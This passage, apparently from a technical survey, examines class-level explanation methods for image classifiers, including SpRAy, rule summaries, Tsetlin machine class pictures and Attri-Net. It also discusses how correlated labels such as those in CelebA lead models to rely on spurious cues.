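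Even when a cluster looks suspicious, the feature its pictures share may have little effect on the model's decisions. Anders and colleagues found a well-separated cluster of garbage truck pictures that all had the same watermark, and LRP gave the watermark high scores. When they added it to every validation picture, accuracy barely changed. When they did the same with a jigsaw pattern found in the class "jigsaw puzzle", accuracy collapsed.

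### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a harder task. They wanted to use its clusters to label every training picture by whether it contained a spurious cue, because many methods for correcting a biased model need such labels. They used five datasets not from the horse experiment, including two made from CelebA, and took attribution scores from inside the network as well as from its input.

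The experiments used 1,000 pictures from each of four datasets, half from each of two classes, chosen to control how strongly a cue was correlated with the class. In the symmetric version, 98 percent of one class had one value of the cue and 98 percent of the other had the opposite value, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98 to 2. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was too small to resample and kept its natural correlation.

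The table gives the accuracy of SpRAy's labels, from the worst to the best of the four combinations of class and cue.

| Pictures | Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of varying brightness | Background brightness | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| CelebA, smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 20–99% | No usable labels |
| CelebA, blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
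| Camelyon17, tissue with or without cancer | Hospital's colour cast | 73–100%, one class only | 65–100% |
| Follicles at two stages of growth | Size | 63–97%, natural correlation | – |

The 20 percent for CelebA Smiling means that SpRAy marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, and only six of them did. There were ten to find. (The text names the symmetric version as one of those without usable labels, but the tables give these figures for it.)

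The result for blond hair is the most relevant to correlated face labels. In the asymmetric version, 98 percent of the blond faces were women, while the other faces were evenly divided. The classifier's accuracy on test faces averaged 76.2 percent over the four combinations of hair and gender, but was only 40.6 percent for the worst combination. SpRAy did not separate the faces by gender, and in many of the plots they were grouped by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to be correlated with blond hair in their small sample, in which case SpRAy may have found a real cue that they were not looking for. They had no background labels and did not test this.

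Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same results. Only the squares gave consistently accurate labels.

The experiment does not refute the original finding. The PASCAL tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, whereas the CelebA watermark was in every picture and varied continuously in opacity. An auditor can also notice that one cluster centres on a tag without a correct label for every picture. But the results are evidence against using SpRAy as an automatic check on a face dataset.

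### When nearly every picture has the cue

The proportions in this study resemble those of strongly correlated face labels. In the invented table of 1,000 faces used earlier to explain MCC, 400 of the 420 faces with lipstick belong to women. If a lipstick classifier uses other signs of gender on all of these faces, most of its maps will look alike and form one large cluster. SpRAy could then separate only the 20 men, and only if their maps were different. If every face in the class had the cue, SpRAy would have no exceptions to separate. Anders and colleagues' method might also give the class a low score, because its maps would contain no distinct groups.

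Averaging is better suited than clustering to a cue that appears in the same place in almost every picture of a class. If 98 percent of the pictures have a watermark in the same corner and the classifier uses it, the average map will show a bright corner. Clustering is most useful for a cue like a tag that appears in only 20 percent of the pictures, which the average dilutes. Neither method helps much when the cue overlaps the evidence the classifier should use or is spread over the whole face. Gender is such a cue, since a classifier can infer it from the hair, eyebrows, chin and make-up.

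### One cue can form several clusters

The two tag clusters in the horse example show another problem. The tag was the same cue in upright and wide pictures, but SpRAy counted it as two strategies. Comparing maps pixel by pixel makes this likely. Suppose three maps each have a score of 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, with the 1 over a tag in the left corner, the same tag in the right corner, and a horse's head. The squared distance between any two of these maps is 2, so the two tag maps are no closer to each other than either is to the head map.

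A tag that appears in 20 percent of the pictures, equally often in each corner, could therefore form four clusters, each containing 5 percent of the pictures, as Hinns and Martens expected for their watermark. If its position varied freely, it might form no cluster. Shrinking the maps helps only with small shifts. Segment Attribution Tables avoid the problem by using named parts. The problem is also smaller for aligned faces, but it remains for hats, hands and objects in the background.

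Another remedy is to cluster attribution scores from a deeper layer, where a channel may respond to the same pattern in different positions. Anders and colleagues found the bare upper bodies by clustering at an intermediate layer, but their laptop class separated best at the input because many of its pictures showed the same laptop lid from the same angle. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of layer affected their results more than any other setting. The best layer depends on how complex the cue is, so someone searching for an unknown cue cannot know in advance which layer to use.

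### Choosing examples and comparing rankings

Other methods separate strategies without clustering pixel maps. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced SP-LIME in 2016 together with LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one example. SP-LIME picks a few of these explanations for a person to read. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, the importance of the feature is

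$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

SP-LIME then repeatedly picks the example that adds the most importance from features not yet shown. In the horse example, with weights of 1, shape has an importance of $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9, and the tag has an importance of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. SP-LIME first picks a picture decided by shape and then one decided by the tag, so two pictures show both strategies. A cue in nearly every picture would also appear among the first picks, but the viewer would not learn how common it was. The method also needs features that the pictures share, such as named parts.

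Global Attribution Mapping, which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns each explanation into a ranking of features and clusters the rankings. It reports the most central ranking in each cluster and the cluster's share of the examples. For the horses, it would report one ranking with shape at the top for 80 percent of the pictures and another with the tag at the top for 20 percent. A tag in a different corner would not form a new cluster as long as it had the same name. If the classifier relied on the tag in nearly every picture, the result would be one large, easy-to-read cluster with the tag at the top. But if the named part were "mouth", the ranking could not distinguish lipstick from a smile.

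*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations* (GALE), by van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas in 2019, compares several ways of combining LIME explanations and finds that the importance formula above does not reliably represent the model's overall behaviour. GALE does not separate strategies, so the total could still hide a 20 percent tag. It is better suited to a cue in nearly every picture. If the model relies on such a cue, the cue should rank high, and removing it should change many predictions.

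ExplainReduce, which Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki published in 2025, starts with a large set of simple local models and keeps a small number that can stand in for the rest. In the horse example, one model based on shape and one based on the tag could replace all 100. If the local models had captured a cue that appears in nearly every picture, it would show up as a large weight in the remaining models. This is less certain when features are strongly correlated. A model that uses lipstick and one that uses eye make-up may fit almost the same faces equally well, so ExplainReduce could keep the wrong one.

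Cohort explanations divide the examples into groups and explain the model's behaviour on each group. This is useful if the groups follow known attributes. For example, separate explanations for men and women wearing lipstick could show a difference that an average over 400 women and 20 men would hide. If an algorithm forms the groups, it may put the 20 men in with the women. If every example has the cue, in this case lipstick, no grouping can compare examples with and without it.

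### Summaries in the form of rules

A rule can keep two strategies separate. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a class with rules such as "bed and wall, or lamp and painting". Each side of the "or" is a combination of objects that is enough for the model to give a high score.

The search for these combinations starts with a completely blurred picture and uncovers one named object at a time. A combination is sufficient if it keeps at least 95 percent of the class score while the rest of the picture stays blurred. Rathore and Tadepalli's part rules use the same test with a threshold of 90 percent. Suppose a bedroom picture scores 10, the bed alone scores 8, the wall alone scores 3, and the two together score 9.6. "Bed and wall" is then sufficient, and it is minimal because neither object is enough alone. If "lamp and painting"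 is also sufficient, the local explanation contains both combinations. Trying every set of objects would take too long, so each step extends only the highest-scoring sets that are not yet sufficient. The search can therefore miss objects that score low separately but high together.

To summarize a class, Vasu and colleagues choose the combination that explains the most pictures, set those pictures aside, and repeat until every picture has an explanation. In the opening example, this gives the rule "horse, or tag", with the horse explaining 80 pictures and the tag 20. Unlike the average, the rule shows that the classifier uses two strategies and how often it uses each.

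Vasu and colleagues suggest that auditors could use these coverage figures to check for hidden spurious cues. But the way the summary is built can hide a cue that is in nearly every picture. Suppose the horse is sufficient in all 100 pictures and the tag is sufficient in 98 of them. The procedure picks "horse", has no pictures left to explain and stops. The tag never appears in the summary, although it could produce a high score in 98 pictures without the horse. If the horse were sufficient in only 97 pictures, the tag would come first instead of being left out.

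Yes/no face labels pose another difficulty because the rules list only things that are present, and the method assumes that uncovering more of a picture generally raises the score. If a Male classifier treats lipstick as evidence against Male, uncovering lipstick on a woman's face would lower the score. Uncovering a man's bare lips might raise it, but the rule could list only "mouth", not "no lipstick".

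The same combination can also be sufficient for several classes. Vasu and colleagues therefore build an ordered list of rules, each with a class, and the first matching rule determines the answer. This suits rooms, which have one label each, but CelebA would need a separate list for each attribute.

*Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), which presents a related framework from Oregon State University, reports that its rules covered 99.3 percent of the test pictures in a dataset of cars. Coverage does not measure whether the rules distinguish one class from another. A rule that requires only a wheel could cover almost any car. The paper also notes that its explanations are not classification rules.

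### Asking questions of the rules

Keeping all the local rules and counting them is one way to find the tag that the greedy summary left out. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the rules in a database that people can search by typing questions in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into a database query, and the system returns figures, a short answer and example pictures. For a question about what appears with sculptures in living rooms, it returned walls in 80 percent of cases and sofas in 60 percent. Walls had a count of 12, so these percentages come from only 15 pictures.

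The language model was trained on 50,000 questions generated from 24 templates. On 500 new questions of the same kinds, the main version, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, returned the right result 95.2 percent of the time, while hand-written text patterns were right 74.4 percent of the time. The model also reached 89.6 percent on a different dataset with its own list of objects. These figures measure how often the right rules were retrieved from the database, not whether those rules describe the classifier correctly.

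Accuracy fell to 35 percent on 300 less familiar questions. It was 45.1 percent for familiar types of question with unusual wording and 19.5 percent for questions that needed new kinds of query. Accuracy was 12 percent on informally worded questions and zero on questions with a double negative. Yet 99.3 percent of the resulting queries ran without an error. When the model could not form the right query, it often used the nearest familiar one. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "graceful degradation", but it means a user can get a fluent answer to a different question without any warning.

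When a cue appears in nearly every picture, counting has an advantage over clustering because it does not need a second group. A user could ask how many explanations for Male contain the mouth and compare that number with the one for Young. This works only if the database lists the mouth as a part and the user thinks to ask about it.

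## How can a model draw the picture of a class from its own parts?

Some classifiers consist of parts that people can read, so a class-level summary can come from those parts instead of from averages, clusters or rule databases that combine explanations of many decisions. One example is the Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018. It consists of yes/no rules that vote for or against each class. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) trained one on seven CelebA attributes and drew a colour picture of each attribute. The pictures for High_Cheekbones and Smiling looked alike, and the researchers concluded that such pictures can reveal biases in a dataset.

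### Rules that vote

A Tsetlin machine accepts only yes/no inputs. *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing* (Glimsdal and Granmo, 2021) explains the machine with film reviews, where each input records whether a certain word occurs. The literals are the inputs and their negations, such as "good" and "not bad". A clause joins literals with AND and fires when all of them are true. On the review "The movie was good, and I had popcorn", the clause "good AND movie" fires. The one-literal clause "not bad" also fires, because the word "bad" is missing.

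Each clause $k$ has a weight $w_{ik}$ for class $i$. The class sum adds up the weights of the clauses that fire:

$$v_i=\sum_k w_{ik}c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the clause fires and 0 otherwise. In multi-label classification, the machine predicts every class with a positive sum. Suppose the two clauses above each have a weight of 1 for "positive review", while "bad" and "horrible AND popcorn" each have a weight of −1. The popcorn review then gets a sum of 2 and is classified as positive.

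Training decides which literals each clause contains. Every clause has one counter per literal, known as a Tsetlin automaton, and includes the literal while the counter is in the upper half of its range. When a clause with a positive weight for a class fires on an example of that class, the counters of the literals that are true in the example go up, and each of the others goes down with probability $1/s$. If the clause does not fire on an example of the class, each of its counters goes down with the same probability, which eventually makes the clause shorter and easier to satisfy. If it fires on an example outside the class, the counters of the literals that are false in that example go up, until the clause includes one of them and stops firing. A larger $s$ makes the random decreases rarer, so the clauses become longer and more specific.

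Only some of the clauses change on each example. For an example of the class, each clause's chance of an update is $(T-v)/2T$, where $T$ is a target for the class sum and $v$ is the current sum, limited to the range from $-T$ to $T$. The chance is one half when the sum is 0 and zero when the sum reaches the target. Other clauses can then specialise in examples the machine still gets wrong.

### Sliding the rules over a picture

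*The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to images. Each clause describes a small square patch and fires if it matches the picture in at least one position. Its literals can also restrict where the patch may be, which matters for faces because a dark patch means something different above the eye than on the chin. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the paper shows four clauses for the digit 0. Each is a pattern of 10 by 10 pixels with a range of allowed positions, and together they trace the outline of a zero. However, Granmo and colleagues chose these four as an illustration, from a machine with 8,000 clauses per digit.

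Positions enter the clause as bits in a thermometer code, in which the number of ones gives the position. Positions 0 to 6 need six bits, so position 3 is 111000 and position 4 is 111100. In an example from Shende and colleagues, a clause includes the first and fourth position bits, written 100100. The fourth bit is 1 only at positions 4, 5 and 6, where the first bit is also 1, so the clause can match only at those positions and only its rightmost 1 matters. A negated literal can set an upper limit. If the clause also included "not the sixth bit", it could match only at positions 4 and 5.

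The same kind of code turns brightness into bits. For the face pictures, Shende and colleagues used eight levels each of red, green and blue.

The original design gave every class its own clauses. Glimsdal and Granmo replaced these with one pool that all classes share, in which each clause has a separate weight for each class, so the same clause can count for one class and against another. Sharing helped most when clauses were scarce. With 50 clauses per class, it raised accuracy from 71.99 to 89.66 percent on a set of handwritten Japanese characters, according to their results table, though their abstract gives the same figures for a set of clothing pictures. The gain suggests that the machine reuses clauses across classes.

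### From clauses to pictures

*Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (Blakely and Granmo, 2020) had already computed feature importance directly from the clauses. Clauses that slide across the picture are harder to summarise, because a 3 by 3 pixel pattern could belong in many places. Shende and colleagues solve this in two ways, one for a single decision and one for a whole class.

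To explain a single decision, the algorithm takes every clause with a positive weight for the class and finds the patches it matches in the input image. It converts the clause's bits back into pixel values, multiplies them by the clause's weight, and pastes the resulting pattern at each matching patch. Ordinary literals go into one layer and negated literals into another. The local picture is the first layer minus the second, so positive values mark what the clauses require and negative values mark what they exclude.

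For a class there is no picture to match, so the algorithm uses a record kept during training of how often each clause fired at each position. It again takes all clauses with a positive weight for the class. It pastes each pattern at every position that the clause's position literals allow, in proportion to how often the clause fired there. With $V_{kp}$ for the relative frequency with which clause $k$ fired at position $p$, and $L_k^+$ and $L_k^-$ for its ordinary and negated literals, the class picture is

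$$I_i=\sum_{k:\,w_{ik}>0} w_{ik}\sum_p V_{kp}\,\big(L_k^+-L_k^-\big)_{\text{pasted at }p}$$

The class picture therefore adds up rules and firing counts rather than averaging local pictures. To see the difference, suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, each white or black, and a patch is two pixels wide. The "bar" clause requires two white pixels. The "edge" clause requires a white pixel followed by one that is not white. For class X, edge has weight 3 and bar has weight 1. For class Y, edge has weight 2 and bar has weight −4.

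Half the training pictures are white-white-black-black. Bar matches the first two pixels and edge matches the middle two, so the class sum is 4 for X and −2 for Y. The other half are black-black-white-black. Only edge fires on these, at the last two pixels, so the class sum is 3 for X and 2 for Y. If each clause's firing frequencies add up to 1, edge has a frequency of 0.5 at each of its two positions and bar has 1 at its only position.

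| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local picture for X, white-white-black-black | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Local picture for X, black-black-white-black | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of these local pictures | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Class picture for X | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Class picture for Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average gives bar half its weight because bar fires on only half the pictures, while the class picture gives it full weight. The gap could be much larger with real data, because a clause that fires on ten faces counts as much in the class picture as one that fires on ten thousand if their weights are equal.

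Pixel 3 has a value of 0 in both class pictures even though edge tests that pixel in every match. At one position edge requires the pixel to be white and at the other black, so the two cancel out. A blank area can therefore come from clauses with opposite requirements, although Shende and colleagues read the blank areas of their digit pictures as places that no clause tests.

The algorithm also leaves out every clause with a negative weight, so the picture for class Y doesn't show that the bar is strong evidence against Y. Before display, Shende and colleagues scale each picture so that its highest value is 1 and its lowest is −1. The picture for X becomes 0.4, 1, 0, −1 and the one for Y stays 0, 1, 0, −1. The two pictures differ only in the first pixel, although the bar counts for X and against Y, and the two classes differ on half the training pictures.

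In this formula, a clause's pattern and firing frequencies are the same for all classes, so the clause adds the same patch at the same places to every class picture in which it appears. Only its weight differs between classes. If two classes have positive weights on the same clauses, in the same proportions, their scaled pictures are identical.

### Seven face attributes

On MNIST, a machine with 2,500 clauses and patches of 10 by 10 pixels classified 98.5 percent of the test digits correctly. Its class pictures look like digits, with the strokes in red and the areas that must stay empty in blue.

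For CelebA, Shende and colleagues chose seven attributes reasonably balanced between "yes" and "no", and reduced the aligned faces to 64 by 64 pixels. The machine had 25,000 clauses with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They compared it with ResNet50, a standard neural network with 50 layers, trained on the same data. The F1 score combines the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true "yes" labels that it predicts correctly.

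| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 86.50% | 86.56% |
| ResNet50 | 88.82% | 88.07% |

The readable model was about two points less accurate, and its 25,000 clauses are still too many for anyone to read one by one. Each clause covers only 9 of the 4,096 pixels. It can require a reddish patch somewhere in the lower middle of the picture, but it cannot identify the patch as a lip. An apparent mouth in a class picture is the sum of many such clauses, which may have come from different faces and may never have fired together.

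For individual faces, Shende and colleagues compared their local pictures with heatmaps from FullGrad, a gradient-based method that they applied to ResNet50. The heatmaps only marked regions, while the Tsetlin pictures reproduced colours and shapes from the photograph. They describe their method as more transparent because each part of the picture can be traced to specific clauses. That is true, but the local pictures omit the clauses that count against the class, so they do not account for the whole class sum. If a face's class sum is close to the threshold, the omitted clauses could have determined the classification.

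The class pictures for High_Cheekbones and Smiling shared most of their patterns, and Male had the most distinctive picture. Shende and colleagues attribute both results to label correlation, because High_Cheekbones and Smiling tend to occur together and Male is negatively correlated with all six other attributes.

### Why correlated labels share clauses

This explanation is plausible because the labels share one pool of clauses. Glimsdal and Granmo update a clause's weight for each label separately. When a clause fires and receives feedback for a label, its weight for that label rises by 1 if the face has the label and falls by 1 if it does not.

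In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faces, 420 are labelled both Smiling and High_Cheekbones, 80 only Smiling, 80 only High_Cheekbones, and 420 neither. A clause that matches the white of the teeth fires on 100 of these faces, 90 of which are smiling. If the clause is related to cheekbones only through smiling, about 77 of the 100 will have the High_Cheekbones label. The clause's weight for Smiling therefore has 90 chances to rise and 10 to fall, while its weight for High_Cheekbones has about 77 chances to rise and 23 to fall. Both weights will probably end up positive, and the teeth will appear in the picture for High_Cheekbones.

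When two labels are negatively correlated, a clause's weights for them move in opposite directions. In the invented table of 1,000 faces used to explain MCC, 20 of the 420 faces with lipstick belong to men. If a clause for red lips fires on 100 such faces, its weight for Male has about 5 chances to rise and 95 to fall. The clause's weight will be negative for Male and positive for Wearing_Lipstick. These counts show only the direction, because the machine picks clauses for feedback at random, and less often as the class sum approaches its target.

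Each clause has a weight for every class but only one set of literals, which also favours sharing clauses between correlated labels. When a clause has a negative weight for a class, firing on a face without that label counts as a success. On most women's faces, feedback for "not Male" and for Wearing_Lipstick therefore refines the red-lips clause in the same way, whereas feedback for two unrelated labels would often conflict.

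The red-lips clause is strong evidence against Male, but it cannot appear in Male's picture because the picture includes only clauses with positive weights. Male's picture has to come from other clauses, such as those for beards or bare lips, so it is distinctive partly because of how the algorithm draws it. If Male and Wearing_Lipstick were exact opposites, the machine could use the same clauses for both with reversed signs, and the two pictures would have no clause in common.

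Choosing balanced attributes does not prevent any of this, because two labels can each be balanced and still be correlated. In the invented example, exactly half the faces are smiling and half have high cheekbones, yet the MCC of the two labels is 0.68, about the same as in CelebA.

### Do the pictures reveal a dataset bias?

Shende and colleagues conclude that the class pictures "reveal dataset biases". Their evidence is one figure with seven pictures, which they compared by eye. They do not measure how similar the pictures are, which would need separate methods, or name any specific bias that the pictures uncovered. They attribute the similarity to a correlation that is already visible in the labels.

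The pictures could still show that the model uses the same patterns as evidence for both attributes, which the labels cannot show, but the clause weights would be a better place to look. Because the classes share a pool of clauses, a researcher could count how many have a high positive weight for both High_Cheekbones and Smiling, and could include those with negative weights as well. Shende and colleagues do not report such a count, which cannot be made as directly in a neural network.

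The comparison also lacks a control. Training the same machine on a selection of faces in which the two labels were uncorrelated would show whether the pictures then become less alike. The pictures might also be more or less alike at other values of a setting called $q$, which controls how much feedback clauses receive from labels that a face does not have. A higher value makes the clauses distinguish better between classes but also makes the machine miss more true labels. The value used, $q=4$, was chosen in a search for the best performance.

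They also did not change a face to see how the outputs respond. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) did this with other CelebA classifiers, and edits meant to change the smiling classifier's output also changed the output of the high cheekbones classifier. Even this kind of reliance would not be a bias if CelebA's labellers counted cheeks raised in a smile as high cheekbones.

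### The same data with a different training rule

The main limitation Shende and colleagues report is that Tsetlin machines are very sensitive to class imbalance, especially with many labels per picture. This kept them from using all 40 CelebA attributes. Glimsdal and Granmo had called the shared pool highly robust to imbalance. When they removed 90 percent of the positive film reviews from the training data, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with a shared pool and by 30.5 points without one. But that task had only two classes. In a test with ten classes of very unequal size, the F1 score for the two rarest classes, with 20 and 10 training pictures, was zero with or without sharing.

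A year later, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) returned to CelebA in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, using all 40 attributes, 80,000 clauses and a new learning rule. Under the old rule, the machine calculates feedback separately for each label, based on how far the label's class sum is from the target. The new rule uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The machine reverses the output of one clause, recalculates the loss, and is more likely to update the clause if the loss changes a lot. Each clause gets at most one update per face. With a loss designed for rare labels, the F1 score averaged over the attributes rose from 55.2 to 63.9 percent.

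Under the old rule, the class pictures for Mustache, Sideburns and Goatee were nearly identical, as were those for Big_Nose and Chubby, but under the new rule all of them were clearly different. The training data and their label correlations were the same, so correlation alone cannot explain the earlier similarity. Park and He report a correlation of 0.513 between Goatee and Sideburns, yet the new machine produced separate pictures for them. Two similar class pictures may therefore mean only that the model has learned neither class well.

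Shende and colleagues also handled chance more carefully in this follow-up. Training involves random choices, so each run produces different clauses and slightly different pictures, and they averaged the 2026 pictures over ten runs. They still compared the pictures by eye, judging a picture better when it marked the part of the face that the label names.

That standard is risky in a search for bias. Under the old rule, the picture for Wearing_Necktie showed the face instead of the area below it. They treat this as a failure to learn the right pattern. But Wearing_Necktie and Male have a correlation of 0.330 according to Park and He, so the model may have been using signs of a man's face as evidence for a tie. In that case, the picture correctly showed that the model relied on a spurious cue. Deciding between these readings would require testing the old model on women wearing ties and men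 without them.

A sensible picture also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. A second version of the new machine, which used cross entropy, the standard loss for classification, also gave Mustache its own picture. But its F1 score for Mustache was 27.6 percent, below the 30.6 percent under the old rule. The gap between picture and performance was even wider in a test on labelling emotions in text, where the words "die", "mourn" and "RIP" dominated the summary for grief, but the new machines scored zero on that label.

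Class summaries of this kind no longer require special code, because *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) presents a software library with functions that compute each literal's importance for a class and draw clauses as image patches.

### Attri-Net

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) built *Attri-Net*, a neural network that also produces class summaries as part of its structure. It checks a chest X-ray for several findings, a multi-label task like labelling faces.

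For each finding $c$, a generator network takes an X-ray $x$ and produces a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that finding. Adding the map to the X-ray gives a counterfactual image, $x+M_c(x)$. Another network learns to tell these altered images from real X-rays without the finding, so the generator has to make convincing changes. A penalty keeps the changes small. An X-ray with an enlarged heart should therefore get a map with strong changes around the heart, and one with a normal heart should get an almost empty map.

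The diagnosis depends only on this map. Attri-Net shrinks it from 320 by 320 to 10 by 10 cells and applies logistic regression, which multiplies each cell by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A reader can see exactly how each cell contributed. But the generator is still an ordinary deep network, and the design provides no way to tell why it made a particular change.

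During training, Attri-Net also learns two class centres for each finding, one for X-rays that have it and one for those that do not. Training pulls each map towards its centre, so a centre approximates the average map of its group. The class-level summary consists of the two centres and the grid of weights, and is closer to an average of local explanations than the Tsetlin class picture is. The centres show how X-rays with and without the finding differ, and the weights show which of these differences the classifier uses and in which direction. The Tsetlin picture merges these two kinds of information.

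Attri-Net was almost as accurate as ResNet50 on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with the finding above one without it, was 0.873, compared with 0.875 for ResNet50. To test whether the maps respond to the finding, Sun and colleagues arranged the maps of one X-ray with the finding and three without it in a grid, and measured the share of their total content that fell in the map of the X-ray with the finding. Attri-Net scored 0.684 on CheXpert, compared with 0.351 for SHAP, the best of the other methods, and 0.25 for chance. But only 0.207 of the content of Attri-Net's maps lay inside areas that experts had marked as diseased, slightly less than SHAP's 0.219.

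Sun and colleagues raised this share to 0.400 by adding guidance, an extra training penalty for changes outside the areas where the disease usually appears. The AUC fell to 0.848, which they take to mean that the unguided model had been using irrelevant features. The training objective strongly affected the explanations, as it did with the Tsetlin machine. On another dataset, ChestX-ray8, a version trained only to classify scored 0.436 on the grid test, and adding the terms for realistic and small changes raised this to 0.954. The AUC rose only from 0.756 to 0.778.

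To test the class summary, the researchers planted a correlation by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert training images with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and to no others. The text was clearly legible in the class centre for cardiomegaly. Of the pixels that made up the tag, 74.7 percent were among the strongest tenth of the centre's pixels. The researchers interpret the score this way, but elsewhere they define it as the share of the strongest pixels that lie on the tag. When they retrained the model with guidance that kept it away from the tag, the score fell to 0.2 percent.

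This is better evidence than the CelebA figure, because the researchers knew which cue the summary should contain and showed that it disappeared when they discouraged the model from using it. But they measured only the class centre, which shows that the generator treats the tag as part of the difference between the groups. The tag is part of that difference in the data whether or not the final step gives it much weight. The researchers had found in earlier work that models trained on such data rely on the tag, but they do not report removing it from test images to see how much this model's predictions changed. They also knew of no other method that gave class-level maps, so they had nothing to compare with. Attri-Net probably works best when the same structures are always in roughly the same place, as they are in chest X-rays and mostly are in aligned faces.

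The tag also appeared faintly in the class centres for edema, which is fluid in the lungs, although nobody had planted a link between the two. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the diseases. If many patients with an enlarged heart also have edema, the tag will be more common on X-rays with edema and will partly predict it. However, a single generator produces the maps for all findings, so what it learned about the tag from enlarged hearts could also have affected its maps for edema. Adding the tag only to X-rays that show an enlarged heart without edema would help separate these explanations, because the tag would then predict the absence of edema.

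## How do correlated labels turn into evidence for the wrong attribute?

Training adjusts a network so that its outputs match the labels more closely. Any feature that helps gains weight, even if it isn't part of what the label means. If nearly all the women in a training set wear lipstick and almost none of the men do, lipstick helps the network predict Male, and ordinary training does not penalize using it. This is also why the clause that matches teeth in the Tsetlin machine gained weight for High_Cheekbones.

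### Two cues for one label

Suppose a classifier uses two yes/no cues to decide whether a face is male. The shape of the jaw gives the right answer on 90 percent of the training faces, and lipstick gives it on 99 percent. Half the faces are male, and the two cues' errors are independent.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the best way to combine such cues, a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982 for committees of experts. Each cue votes +1 or −1, and the sign of the weighted sum decides. The rule makes the fewest errors if a cue that is right with probability $p$ has the weight

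$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the log-odds of the cue being right. For the jaw it is log 9, or 2.2, and for lipstick it is log 99, or 4.6. Lipstick has about twice the weight, so it wins whenever the cues disagree. Among 1,000 training faces, the expected numbers are:

| | Lipstick right | Lipstick wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw right | 891 | 9 |
| Jaw wrong | 99 | 1 |

The cues disagree on 108 faces, and lipstick indicates the correct label for 99 of them. A classifier that always follows the lipstick cue labels 990 faces correctly, and no other combination of the two cues does better.

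This classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent on faces where half the men and half the women wear lipstick, because lipstick no longer helps tell them apart. A classifier that used only the jaw would be 90 percent accurate on both sets. But it would make 100 mistakes on the training faces, where the lipstick classifier makes 10, so training favours the lipstick classifier.

A class-level summary that divided credit by weight would assign 68 percent to lipstick and 32 percent to the jaw, and it would be faithful to the classifier's scores. But the jaw changes only the classifier's confidence, never its decision. That confidence should be 99.9 percent when the cues agree and 91.7 percent when they disagree. A summary that counted how often removing a cue changes the answer would assign the jaw zero credit, and it would be just as faithful.

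Real cues are rarely independent, and Berend and Kontorovich identify independence as the truly restrictive assumption. Lipstick and eye make-up tend to appear on the same faces, so adding their log-odds would count much of the evidence twice.

### Easy cues and reliable cues

Neural networks also depart from the voting rule because some features are easier for them to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it.

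In one experiment, ResNet-18, a standard image network, learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square in random positions, where the colour of each shape gave evidence about the label. When both colours were equally reliable, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this preference grew with the difference in size. At a size ratio of four, it favoured the larger circle even when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's.

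They also analysed a simplified two-layer network, in which each feature has an availability $a$ and a number $\mu$ that rises with its predictivity. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, while a purely linear network has no bias towards available features. In their model, a feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 99 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 2.33. The ReLU network would therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature were more than about 1.8 times as available. The derivation needs several approximations, so this figure illustrates the trade-off and should not be applied to a real face classifier.

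Hermann and colleagues trained networks to predict Attractive from face images and varied how well Smiling predicted it in the training data. As Smiling became more predictive, accuracy rose on faces where the two labels agreed and fell on faces where they disagreed. Both changes were much larger than for a statistically optimal classifier. They conclude that Smiling is more available than Attractive. This is plausible because a smile changes the mouth and cheeks in a regular way, while Attractive depends on the whole face and on the labeller's taste.

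An easy cue can also hinder learning of a harder one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a two-layer network that classifies lists of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is informative alone. The third entry is an easy cue that matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

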